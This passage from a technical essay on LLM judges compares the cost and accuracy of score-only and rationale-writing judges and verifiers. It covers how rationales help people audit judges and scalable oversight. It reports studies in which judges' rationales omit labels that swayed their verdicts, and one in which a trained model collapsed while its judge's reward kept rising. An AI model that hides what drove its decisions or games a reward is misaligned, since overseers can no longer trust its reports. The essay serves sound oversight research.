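| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores, with criterion | 81.5% | 1.2× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight scores, with criterion | 85.8% | 1.3× |

The criterion raised accuracy by 3 points overall. Accuracy rose by 12 points in mathematics and about 3 in safety, but the changes in the other categories could be due to chance. In the worked example above, adding a 30-token sentence to every prompt would cost about $100, compared with $4,000 for rationales.

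Small models gained the most from repeated scoring. GPT-5.4 mini with eight scores and a criterion was as accurate as GPT-5.4 with eight scores, at about a quarter of the cost. Lail and Markham describe the best result, from Claude Haiku 4.5, as a gain of 13.5 points. But that figure compares eight scores from Haiku with a single score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more expensive model, so it combines the effects of repeated scoring and changing models. The gain of 11.9 points for GPT-5.4 is a better estimate of what repeated scoring and a criterion achieve together.

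Part of that gain comes from breaking ties. With one whole-number score per response, GPT-5.4 had a tie for first place in 20.4% of the examples, all of which counted as errors. Averaging eight scores per response reduced ties to 4.5%. A developer who only needs a judge to accept or reject single actions may therefore gain less. A developer who needs to rank actions might break most of the ties with less computation by taking the probability-weighted mean score from a single call, as Wang and colleagues did.

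The prompt asked these judges for a short explanation before each score, so none was score-only, but the cost of the explanations can still be estimated. Lail and Markham assumed that the provider charges for the input once and for the output eight times. If eight outputs make the bill five times as large, one output must account for about 57% of the original bill. Without explanations, the single-score judge would therefore have cost less than half as much. The examples were short, averaging 576 tokens, so explanations made up a larger share of the bill than they would for an agent with a long history. By the same arithmetic, three scores would cost about 2.1 times the original bill, and they captured about 70% of the gain from eight.

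Lail and Markham didn't test whether eight scores without explanations would help as much as eight scores with them. They also turned off the models' reasoning modes and suggest that reasoning may reduce the same random variation in scores that an ensemble averages out. A developer who already pays for reasoning traces might therefore gain less from an ensemble.

Spending more on a judge doesn't always make it better. In the same experiments, showing the judge an example that had already been scored improved single scores by 1 or 2 points but didn't help when the judge scored eight times. Combining that example, the criterion and scores from two models cost 6.8 times the baseline and reached 82.6%, no better than the cheaper GPT-5.4 ensemble with a criterion. RAND also found that splitting a rubric into separate criteria made its graders less accurate.

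An option that uses less computation can still cost more money. For the largest judge that Jayarao and colleagues tested, a reasoning trace added 10.5 points of accuracy for 1.8 times the computation, while seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points for 8.2 times the computation. They measured computation in arithmetic operations, which are about the same for an input token as for an output token. But a trace is billed as output, and the worked examples are input that the developer can cache. If nearly all the tokens in the original judgement were input, then at the prices above the trace would raise the bill to about 5 times the original, and the cached examples would raise it to about 1.7 times.

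Another way to save money is to judge less often. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that checking a model's work less often than at every step could improve accuracy with less computation, although frequent checks were often safer on very small compute budgets. In the worked example, scoring every second step would save $4,800, more than the rationales cost. The developer would have to test whether an agent learns as well from half as many scores.

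### Score-only and written checks on the same budget

The most direct way to account for the computation used to write text is to give two methods the same compute budget and see which does better. Researchers have compared verifiers with majority voting this way. In both methods, a model generates several solutions to a problem. A verifier then checks the solutions to help choose the final answer, while a majority vote picks the most common answer and needs almost no further computation.

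Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared majority voting with a verifier that writes out its checks. If the model generates S solutions and the verifier checks each one V times, the computation is proportional to

S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a written check divided by the length of a solution. In their main experiment, λ was 2 and V was 32, so generating and checking one solution cost as much as generating 65 solutions without checks. When both methods had the same number of solutions, the verifier looked better, and it matched the majority vote with a quarter as many. When both had the same amount of computation, the verifier needed up to 8 times as much to match the vote, and 128 times as much to improve on the vote's best result by 3.8%. Written checks were most useful on hard problems, where the most common answer is more likely to be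 wrong.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared a score-only verifier with a text-generating one on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. Generating 32 solutions took about 24 minutes on one graphics processor. The score-only verifier scored them all in 1.7 seconds, while the text-generating verifier took 57 minutes to check all 32 twice.

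Choosing the solution that the score-only verifier scored highest gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote. Combining the scores with the vote gave 69.1%, with 2% more computation than the vote alone. On budgets of less than 22.5 minutes per problem, this combination did better than the text-generating verifier, by as much as 15.3 points. On larger budgets, the text-generating verifier did better, because generating more solutions no longer helped much and careful checking helped more.

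The score-only method's 15.3-point lead came at a budget that favored it, 13.8 minutes. According to the timings Montgomery and colleagues report, that is enough time to generate and score 16 solutions, but to generate and check only one in writing, so the text-generating verifier had no alternatives to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, when that verifier could compare about four solutions, the lead was 2.8 points.

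The two verifiers also differed in size. The score-only verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and the text-generating one had 32 billion, about 21 times as many. A single round of written checks used 76 times as much computation as scoring, mostly because the model was larger. The writing itself probably accounts for a factor of three or four, close to the effect of a 2,000-token trace on the bill in the worked example. A comparison of verifiers of equal size would be more favourable to written checks. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that text-generating verifiers typically beat score-only ones built from the same model on some reasoning tasks, though they usually take longer.

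In both experiments, the written checks could overtake the cheaper method on a large budget only because they improved the verifier's verdicts. A rationale that doesn't improve accuracy can't do this at any budget. A developer who only wants to choose the right answer should therefore always spend the money on more solutions or a better judge, so the rationale has to be justified by what people can do with it.

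## How rationales help people find and repair a judge's errors

Rationales are most useful to a developer who wants to know why a judge makes errors. They can also help people find judges that reach the right verdicts for bad reasons, which can't be seen from accuracy figures. They help less when readers can't check the claims in them, and a developer can learn a lot about a judge without written rationales.

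### Debugging a judge step by step

Suppose a judge has scored 1,000 of the coding agent's actions, and engineers disagree with 60 of the verdicts. The developer takes these 60 and adds 40 random verdicts that the engineers agreed with, since the judge may have reached some of those for bad reasons. For each verdict, a reviewer looks at the action and the evidence, forms an opinion, and only then reads the rationale and checks its claims. At five minutes each and $50 an hour, the 100 checks cost about $420.

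The reviewer then groups the faults, because different faults need different repairs.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Misread rubric | The rubric forbids reducing test coverage. The judge rejects the deletion of an exact duplicate because "any deletion reduces coverage". | Define coverage in the rubric and add an example of an acceptable deletion. |
| Invented fact | The judge cites a rule about expired cards that the specification doesn't contain. | Require a quotation for each claim, and have a program check that the quotation occurs in the input. |
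| Missed evidence | The judge cites the refund requirement but overlooks a note that it lapsed last year. | Make sure the prompt includes the note, and tell the judge to look for later changes. |

Some disputes will turn out to be the engineer's mistake, and the developer should then correct the label. In others, the rationale won't support the verdict. But *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, reports that when judges disagreed with the human labels, 65.8% of their rationales still supported their verdicts. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic test tends to miss rationales that support their verdicts. A rationale that fits its verdict is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right. But if a coherent rationale leads to a wrong verdict, it must contain a false or irrelevant claim or omit something important, so the reviewer knows what to look for.

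Next, the developer changes the prompt to fix one group of faults and runs the old and new versions on fresh items. Suppose that on 1,000 new items the change corrects 25 wrong verdicts and makes 7 correct ones wrong. Accuracy has then risen by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.9 by the earlier formula for paired comparisons. Rationales can therefore help make later verdicts more accurate even when they don't improve the verdicts they accompany.

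A developer could also skip reading the rationales and try different prompts instead. At the prices used earlier, running a score-only judge on 1,000 items costs about $3, so testing ten prompts would cost about $30, much less than the reviewer's time. But the best of ten prompts on a single set of items may have scored highest by luck. Someone also has to think of the right change, and a developer who doesn't know that the judge overlooks lapsed requirements is unlikely to write a prompt that mentions them.

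In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) carried out the first half of this procedure. Their judge scored 3,560 one-sentence interpretations of interviews with mathematics teachers and gave a short explanation with each score. They kept the explanations to examine later, had trained raters score 60 of the interpretations, and looked at where the raters and the judge differed most. The judge mis-scored faithfulness and correctness mainly on non-literal and nuanced remarks. They concluded that such judges are better suited to screening out weak models than to replacing human raters. A developer could have found this pattern from the scores and interviews alone, but would need the explanations to see how the judge had applied its rubric to a particular remark.

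### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Suppose the judge correctly gives the deletion of the refund test a score of 3, but its rationale is that the agent's description of the change is too short. If that is what lowered the score, the agent can delete the next important test with a longer description and perhaps receive an 8. A score-only judge with the same weakness would also return a 3, and the developer would count the verdict as correct. With the rationale, the developer knows to resubmit the same deletion with a longer description and see whether the score rises. The developer needs to run this check because the stated reason may not be the real one.

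Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found a real case much like this one. A user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second of two responses, mainly because the first left out the game's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second response, but it praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. The larger model o3 reached the same verdict after checking the length and the name.

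To measure how common this is, they took human preferences that came with written reasons and had GPT-5 split the reasons into separate points. Each of 19 judges then listed its five main reasons, and another model matched these one to one with the human points. A judge's score on an item is the share of human points that its reasons matched. Even the best judges averaged only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although the two were about equally accurate.

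A low score doesn't prove that a judge reasoned badly, since its reasons may be good ones that the human experts didn't write down. *Judging the Justification* (2026) therefore evaluates whether the stated reasons are valid and well supported, rather than whether they match a reference.

Poor reasons may also predict what happens when a developer uses the judge to train another model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two open judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks, including 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3. The paper also measured *spurious correctness*, the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose rationale misses the reasons in a reference judgement. It was 40.0% for Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for RRM-32B.

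Each judge supplied the reward for training the same small chat model. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the chat model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B, the reward kept rising during training while the chat model's performance collapsed.

Lai and colleagues also combined accuracy, A, and spurious correctness, S, into one measure,

F = A(1 − S),

which is the share of all items on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. Across the judges they used for training, the correlation between F on HelpSteer3 and the trained model's performance was 0.947, compared with only 0.366 for accuracy.

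The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Among the six other judges with reported training results, the correlation is about 0.90 for F and 0.81 for accuracy. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation for accuracy among these six is about 0.65. Accuracy was therefore a reasonable guide for most of the judges but did not identify RRM-32B, which failed badly. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and graded the rationales against them, which may favour judges whose arguments resemble its own. It also had the lowest rate of spurious correctness, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3.

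Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its rate of spurious correctness (correct verdicts with faulty reasons) rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded the judge only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and spurious correctness fell to 29.2%. A chat model trained with this second judge averaged 61.7, compared with 59.4 for one trained with the verdict-only judge.

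Their results also show that a reasoning trace can improve a judge's reasons without improving its verdicts. On HelpSteer3, the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3-4B were about equally accurate (72.5% and 72.8%), but spurious correctness was 34.9% for the thinking version and 44.8% for the ordinary one. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, though DeepSeek-V3.2 gave slightly worse reasons when it used a trace. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss the improvement in the first two models.

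### Cases that nobody can label

Developers can measure a judge's accuracy only where they have trusted labels, and people can label only work they can assess. But developers also want judges for work that is too long or difficult for people to assess. *Scalable oversight* is research on how people can supervise AI systems in such cases, and it provides the strongest argument for rationales that don't improve measured accuracy.

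Suppose one judge looks for required behaviour that a change would remove, and another looks at how carefully the agent has described the change. The two are equally accurate on the labelled cases, where careless changes usually have careless descriptions. Then a more capable agent proposes a 5,000-line change to the payment system and describes every part of it well. The judges may disagree, and no engineer can say with confidence which is right. Their equal accuracy on the labelled cases doesn't help, because a careful description no longer indicates a good change.

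If the two judges give only scores, the engineer has nothing more to examine. But if the first judge writes that the change removes the check for duplicate refunds, the engineer can look for that check without assessing the other 5,000 lines. If the second judge writes only about the clear descriptions, the engineer knows to give its high score little weight.

The training experiment with Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B somewhat supports this argument, because the two judges looked similar on fixed benchmarks but differed once a model had learned to produce new kinds of answers. But it isn't a direct test, because the researchers could still measure the trained model's performance. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a post on the Alignment Forum, claims more broadly that AI help in noticing subtle problems is a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems.

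A rationale doesn't help people find a judge's errors if they can't check its claims. An engineer who doesn't know the payment system may not be able to tell whether a check for duplicate refunds is missing or has moved to another file. The rationale may then give the engineer more to read without making the verdict easier to assess.

### When checking a claim is easier than judging

A judge's claim is easiest to check when it identifies a specific fault in a specific place. A reader can then redo a calculation, open a cited passage, run a test that supposedly fails, or count the characters in an advertisement. The judge has already done the hard part, which is finding the fault.

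Checking that something is absent is much harder than checking that it is present. A reader can check the claim "this test covers refunds to expired cards" by looking at the test, but may have to search the whole project to check that "nothing else depends on this test." Rationales tend to help more with rejections than with approvals, because a judge can support a rejection by pointing to a single fault but can support an approval only by claiming that there is no serious fault. This matters for safety because wrong approvals are often more harmful than wrong rejections.

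Checking is also hard when the claim is a forecast, a matter of taste, or a balance between several considerations. A step-value judge's verdict is partly a forecast, so an engineer can confirm what the refund test covers, but not whether deleting it would hurt the project in six months.

Early experiments on critiques were encouraging. A critique describes faults instead of giving reasons for a verdict, but like a rationale, it contains claims a reader can check. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws other people had planted to mislead readers.

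CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to criticise code, gave similar results. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people who reviewed code with its help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. CriticGPT also invented some bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. The reviewers could evidently check and reject some of the critic's claims.

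*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested readers who were much less able to check. Each of the 192 participants got four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question, talked to GPT-3.5 about it, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

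Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. They ended with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong. In 20 of these, the model changed its answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, worked out the answer from what the model told them, or both.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the other participants where the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs another test. If the result is confirmed, a rationale that also gives the best case against the verdict may help readers more than one that only defends it.

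The same researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either alone. Part of that success probably came from people having information the model didn't have. An engineer reviewing a familiar project often has this advantage, so a rationale should help more in that case than in an unfamiliar field.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on whether checking is easier. In the study, 32 graduates answered multiple-choice questions. Some answered alone, some saw two other people's answers, and some also saw two people's critiques of those answers. In school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for people answering alone to 82.5% with the answers and 90.6% with the critiques as well, while the time per question hardly changed.

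Writing those answers and critiques takes work, so Wen and colleagues also compared the last group with a majority vote of five people working alone, which takes about the same total effort. The critiques still gave better results on all five tasks, by 8.8 points in mathematics but only 1.6 points in puzzles about figures.

The effect was smaller and less reliable when AI models wrote the answers and critiques. The table shows how accurate people were on two harder tasks.

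| Task and AI model | Alone | With two AI answers | With two AI critiques as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

The last two columns are the closest to a comparison with and without a rationale. The percentages fit tests of 64 questions, so the critiques changed the number of right answers by two, one, five and minus two. The average gain is about 2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The English results also suggest that critiques from a stronger model aren't necessarily more useful to readers, who may have trouble spotting its mistakes.

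Critiques help little when a model can't detect the error. In further tests without people, Wen and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model two wrong answers to criticise, and it found the right answer only 1.1% of the time.

A critique also affects which faults its readers think about. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI critique to rate a conference paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show whether the critique led them to a fairer rating or drew them all toward the same few points.

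Together, these experiments suggest that reasons help readers much more when they can check the claims, as in code review, than when they have to take them on trust. None of the experiments gave one group a judge's score and another group the same score with its reasons, which would be the most direct test.

### Auditing a judge without its reasons

Developers can find many of a judge's errors without any rationale. The simplest method is to have people label a fresh sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) describes such an audit of a judge that decided whether a predicted edit request matched the user's actual request. The judge voted three times on each pair, and a human annotator agreed with its majority verdict on 93 of 100 pairs.

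A split vote by the judge was some indication of an error. The annotator agreed with 95% of the unanimous verdicts but with only two of the four split ones. However, five of the seven disagreements were over unanimous verdicts, so a developer who reviewed only split votes would have missed most of them.

Developers also benefit from knowing how often people disagree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators checked a judge's decisions on whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. They agreed with the judge in 86.7% of comparisons and with each other in 88.9%. A developer who treated every disagreement as the judge's mistake would spend a lot of time on cases that are hard to judge.

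Developers can reuse labels across judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used three expert labels on each of 1,994 samples to evaluate 54 judges. Rationales are specific to one judge, so a reviewer has to read new ones after each change of model or prompt.

With enough labels, a developer can also compare error rates by category, such as wrong acceptances versus wrong rejections, or deletions versus additions. The comparison shows where the errors are but not why they occur. A judge that wrongly rejects 20% of deletions and 3% of other changes may be misreading the rubric, relying on an old specification, or reacting to the word "delete".

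A developer can distinguish between these explanations by changing one feature of the input at a time, as in the earlier tests with added cues and swapped answers. *Tampered ML* (2026) applies this method to plans for machine-learning experiments. The judge has to choose the sound plan from two that differ only in one planted flaw. Leading models missed many of the flaws, and their choices also depended on the order of the plans.

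Planted flaws partly answer the argument from unlabelled cases, because whoever plants a flaw knows the right verdict even if a reader would struggle to find the flaw. But someone has to think of each flaw before planting it. Real plans can also have several weaknesses at once and no clean version for comparison, so *Tampered ML* treats its own accuracy figures as optimistic.

Developers can use the same method to test anyone who checks rationales. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a test in which one model writes a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, and another has to notice that the explanation is wrong. A developer could mix similar cases into a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

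A rationale mainly adds to these methods a specific guess about the cause of an error. An engineer who reads that the judge rejected a deletion because of an outdated specification can remove the specification and run the case again. Without that guess, the engineer may have to try dozens of changes. The text-free methods are still needed to confirm the guess, and they can also reveal a cue that the judge never mentions. They are better for estimating how often a judge is wrong, but a rationale can help explain a single error, even in a category with too few cases to measure an error rate.

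### Critiques that an agent acts on

Written reasons can also directly improve an agent's work, apart from any effect on the judge's accuracy or people's ability to audit it. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) had an agent propose five actions at each step in simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks. A critic model assessed each action and suggested improvements, and the agent then chose what to do. The agent averaged 12.65 out of 100 without feedback, 23.64 with numerical scores from a trained model, and 61.44 with critiques from a trained critic. It scored only 10.19 when it criticised its own actions, so the quality of the critique matters. Critiques helped less once the agent had been trained on expert examples. It then scored 51.66 without feedback, 56.08 with numerical scores and 62.21 with the critic. These critiques contained advice as well as reasons,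 so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary rationale would have helped as much. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) requires a critique to be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix each one. A rationale that says why the coding agent shouldn't delete the refund test may be enough for an auditor, but the agent also needs to know that it should repair the refund code instead.

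## Whether the rationale reflects how the judge decided

A judge's rationale can leave out something that influenced its verdict. In several experiments, changing a label on an otherwise identical text changed many verdicts, yet most judges rarely mentioned the label in their rationales. So developers can't rely on a rationale to show how the judge decided. The rationale's claims about the judged work may still be true, and people can check them.

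### Testing a rationale by changing a cue

Nobody can directly observe a language model's reasons for a verdict, so researchers test a rationale's faithfulness by changing one cue. As in the earlier tests with added cues, they check whether the verdict changes, but they also record whether the rationale mentions the cue.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple describe the ideal with two equations. Let X be the judged texts, C the cue, r the verdict and e the rationale. A judge is *cue-invariant* when

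Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X) and E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X],

where φ is a measurable property of the rationale, such as how much it praises a text for detail. In words, changing the cue alters neither the chance of each verdict nor, on average, the content of the reasons.

Cue-invariance and faithfulness are different properties. A judge that ignores every label may still misreport how it weighed accuracy against length, while a judge that follows a label and gives it as a reason is biased but faithful. The two observations together give four cases.

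| | Rationale mentions the cue | Rationale doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | Biased, but open about it | Biased and unfaithful |
| Verdict stays the same | May name a factor that made no difference | No sign of a problem with this cue |

Suppose a developer suspects that the coding agent's judge marks down proposals when it sees that they come from a cheap model. The developer submits 500 proposals twice, once with a cheap model's name and once with an expensive model's name. The judge approves 50 proposals only under the expensive model's name and 10 only under the cheap model's name. By the earlier formula for paired comparisons, the expensive model's name raises the approval rate by 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 11. If the rationales mention the name for only 3 of the 60 proposals whose verdict changed, the judge is relying on the name without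 reporting it. At the prices used earlier, the 1,000 judgements with rationales would cost a little over $4.

The developer should look mainly at the rationales for those 60 proposals. On the other 440, the name made no visible difference, so there was less reason for a faithful rationale to mention it. Rerunning some proposals with a harmless change to the prompt also helps, because a few verdicts may flip whenever the wording changes.

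### Judges that rarely mention the label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues ran a test of this kind on six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026). They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They attached an invented label to each text, such as a writing date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. Each judge gave its choice first, then a brief reason.

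The table gives their results for the stories. "Shift" is the percentage-point difference in how often the judge chose the first story between the two arrangements of the labels. Positive values mean the judge favoured the newer story or the educated author. "Mentioned" is the share of rationales that referred to the label.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
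|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

A shift of 71 points means Claude 3 Haiku's choice followed the date in at least 71 of the 100 pairs. If its rationales reflected how it decided, at least 71% of them would have mentioned the date, but none did.

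Averaged over all labels and judges, rationales mentioned the label somewhat more often on factual questions (10%) than on stories (2%). The shift was 18 points on factual questions and 23 points on stories. Most of the mentions came from Qwen3 and Gemma, which referred to the author's education in 76% and 58% of their rationales on factual questions. Mentioning the label didn't make them less biased, though. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and still shifted by 37 points.

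A mention doesn't prove that the label had any influence either. On factual questions, 46% of Qwen3's rationales mentioned the author's ethnicity, but the model's choices shifted by only 3 points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs. The shift is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out. Gender labels had no consistent effect, and no rationale mentioned them, as you would expect if the rationales were faithful.

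Some of these labels might deserve a little weight. An answer about medicine from 2025 is more likely to be up to date than one from 1950, and a judge could reasonably take that into account. But a reader who sees only praise for the answer's clarity won't know that the date affected the decision.

In an earlier and smaller experiment, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) found no mention of a label in any rationale from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges explained their choices by qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. Yet GPT-4o chose the first answer to a factual question 72% of the time when that answer was labelled with the newer date and 42% when it was labelled with the older one. Several of the GPT-4o figures appear in both papers, so the two are not independent evidence.

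These judges are from 2024 and 2025, and such simple labels may not sway newer ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that cue tests become less informative as models improve. If a judge ignores the label, a developer has no changed verdicts with rationales to examine. Passing such a test shows only that this label doesn't sway the judge, not that its rationales are faithful about anything else.

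### Rationales that change while the verdict stays the same

Tapwal and colleagues also studied how labels affect the rationale. They built a data set of 1,000 summaries and used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges: Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr. In most of their experiments, one language model had written both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of each other, so neither was clearly better. Two people checked 100 pairs. One called 94 of them ties, and the other called 92 ties.

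Each judge compared the summaries under five conditions:

- **Blind.** The judge saw no labels.
- **True.** One label attributed its summary to a language model and the other to an older method that extracts sentences from the document. For the paraphrases, the second label was in fact wrong, but the test needs only its effect.
- **Flipped.** The two labels changed places.
- **Placebo.** The summaries carried credible-looking badges with no information in them.
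- **Revealed.** The judge gave a verdict under flipped labels, then saw the true ones and could revise it.

Labels had a large effect when the judges gave a direct verdict with a brief explanation. Gemma chose the first summary 540 times out of 1,000 without labels, and every time with true labels, which attributed that summary to a language model. With true labels, Mistral and Zephyr also chose it every time, while Llama chose it 860 times and Qwen 750 times. Even the placebo badges moved Gemma's count to 960 and Qwen's to 230. Over 1,000 decisions, a share near one half varies by chance by only about 3 percentage points either way, so these changes are far too large to be sampling noise.

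The results with flipped labels are harder to interpret. According to the main text, the direct verdicts hardly moved toward the flipped labels, but the appendix classifies the same judges as strongly influenced because they still chose the first summary at least 750 times. If the labels really changed places, the judges moved away from the summary that now carried the language-model label, so it is unclear whether they followed the labels or favored one summary whenever any label was present.

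The rationales changed even where the verdict didn't. Tapwal and colleagues measured the distance between a judge's explanations with and without labels as

δ = (1 − cos) / 2,

where cos is the similarity between numerical representations of the two texts. The distance is 0 for identical explanations and at most 1. They report values of about 0.75 to 0.81 for all five judges, which they take as substantial rewriting.

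The size of this change is doubtful. A distance of 0.78 implies a cosine of −0.56, which would be strange for two explanations of the same pair of summaries, and the same measure gave only 0.08 to 0.28 in the tests of length and tone. The rationales probably did change, but they could give the same reasons in different words. Comparing them with explanations written after a harmless edit to the prompt would show how much of the change came from the label.

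A second, more informative measure records whether the explanation sounded more like a description of the side the label favoured. This was true of about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's, but of at most about 10% of the other three judges'. The effect was about as strong with placebo badges as with real labels. So at least two judges partly rewrote their reasons to fit a label, even when it hadn't changed their decision.

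### Locking the evidence before the score

Tapwal and colleagues compared direct verdicts with two other procedures. In one, the prompt told the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the other, *Proof-Before-Preference* (described earlier), the judge first records notes and quotations and may not give a verdict. Once these are locked, it scores each criterion from 0 to 5, and the totals decide the verdict.

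Besides changing the labels, they padded one summary with redundant text or reworded it to sound more confident, without altering its facts. The table gives the range across the five judges.

| | Direct verdict | Criterion by criterion | Evidence locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed after the true labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift toward the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
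| Shift toward the confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Explanations that echoed the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Explanations that echoed the confident tone | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

The judges were easier to sway when they considered each criterion. This is probably because a judge can mistake padding for completeness and an assertive tone for fluency, so the criteria give it a reason to reward both. A rubric can therefore improve accuracy, as it did in the safety comparisons described earlier, and still make a judge more susceptible to style. However, the printed prompts for direct and criterion-based judging both ask for the verdict before the explanation, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when a judge writes its reasons first.

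Evidence locking did much better, but mostly by producing ties. Without labels, these judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties. That was usually the right answer for paraphrases, and if a judge calls a pair a tie under every label, it has no preference that a label could change. The experiment doesn't show whether locking would protect a judge when one summary is slightly better and the other sounds more impressive. A developer could test this by planting a small error in the more confident of two summaries.

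The figures for Gemma also suggest that the locked notes don't fully determine the judge's verdicts. With flipped labels, Gemma called 923 of 1,000 pairs ties and expressed a preference on the other 77. When it was then given the true labels, it changed 22% of its verdicts. If this figure covers the same pairs, at least 143 ties must have become preferences. Yet when Gemma had the true labels from the start, it called 925 pairs ties. Perhaps the correction itself prompted many of the revisions, because the judge treated it as evidence that its verdict was wrong.

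Locking also allows bias at the first step. The printed prompt for Proof-Before-Preference still shows the labels, so they can influence which passages the judge quotes. In the coding example, a judge that sees the name of a cheap model might quote the specification's refund requirement and leave out the note that the requirement had lapsed. Every later step would then follow correctly from one-sided evidence. If the developer knows about a cue and can remove it, hiding it is simpler and safer than locking. Locking is more useful for cues such as length and tone, which are part of the text the judge has to read.

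The evidence for locking comes only from small judges comparing summaries. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and their measures of how explanations changed depend on the model that scored them. They also didn't measure the cost of the extra steps. The difference between 0–2 points and 4–14 points in the table is probably real, since each condition had 1,000 decisions, but any difference between direct and criterion-based judging is less certain because their ranges overlap.

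### Why neither order guarantees faithfulness

When a judge gives its score before its rationale, the rationale may still include the right factors, since the same model produces both from the same input. But the rationale has to fit the score already given, and nothing in the procedure makes the model mention the cue. The experiments with dates and education used this order.

A rationale-first judge can be unfaithful even though its reasons can influence the verdict, because a cue can still affect the score in two ways. It can do so directly, since the earlier formula for such judges, r = h(x, s, z), includes the original input as well as the written reasons z. It can also affect which reasons the judge writes. Those reasons then help produce the score, but the rationale doesn't mention the cue that led the judge to choose them.

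Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found what looks like an example of the second route. They studied seven models that reasoned in writing about hiring, loans and university admissions. A program generated guesses about what might influence the decisions, then edited each application to make a factor more or less prominent. They counted a factor as an unreported bias if a statistical test showed that it changed decisions more often in one direction than the other, and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

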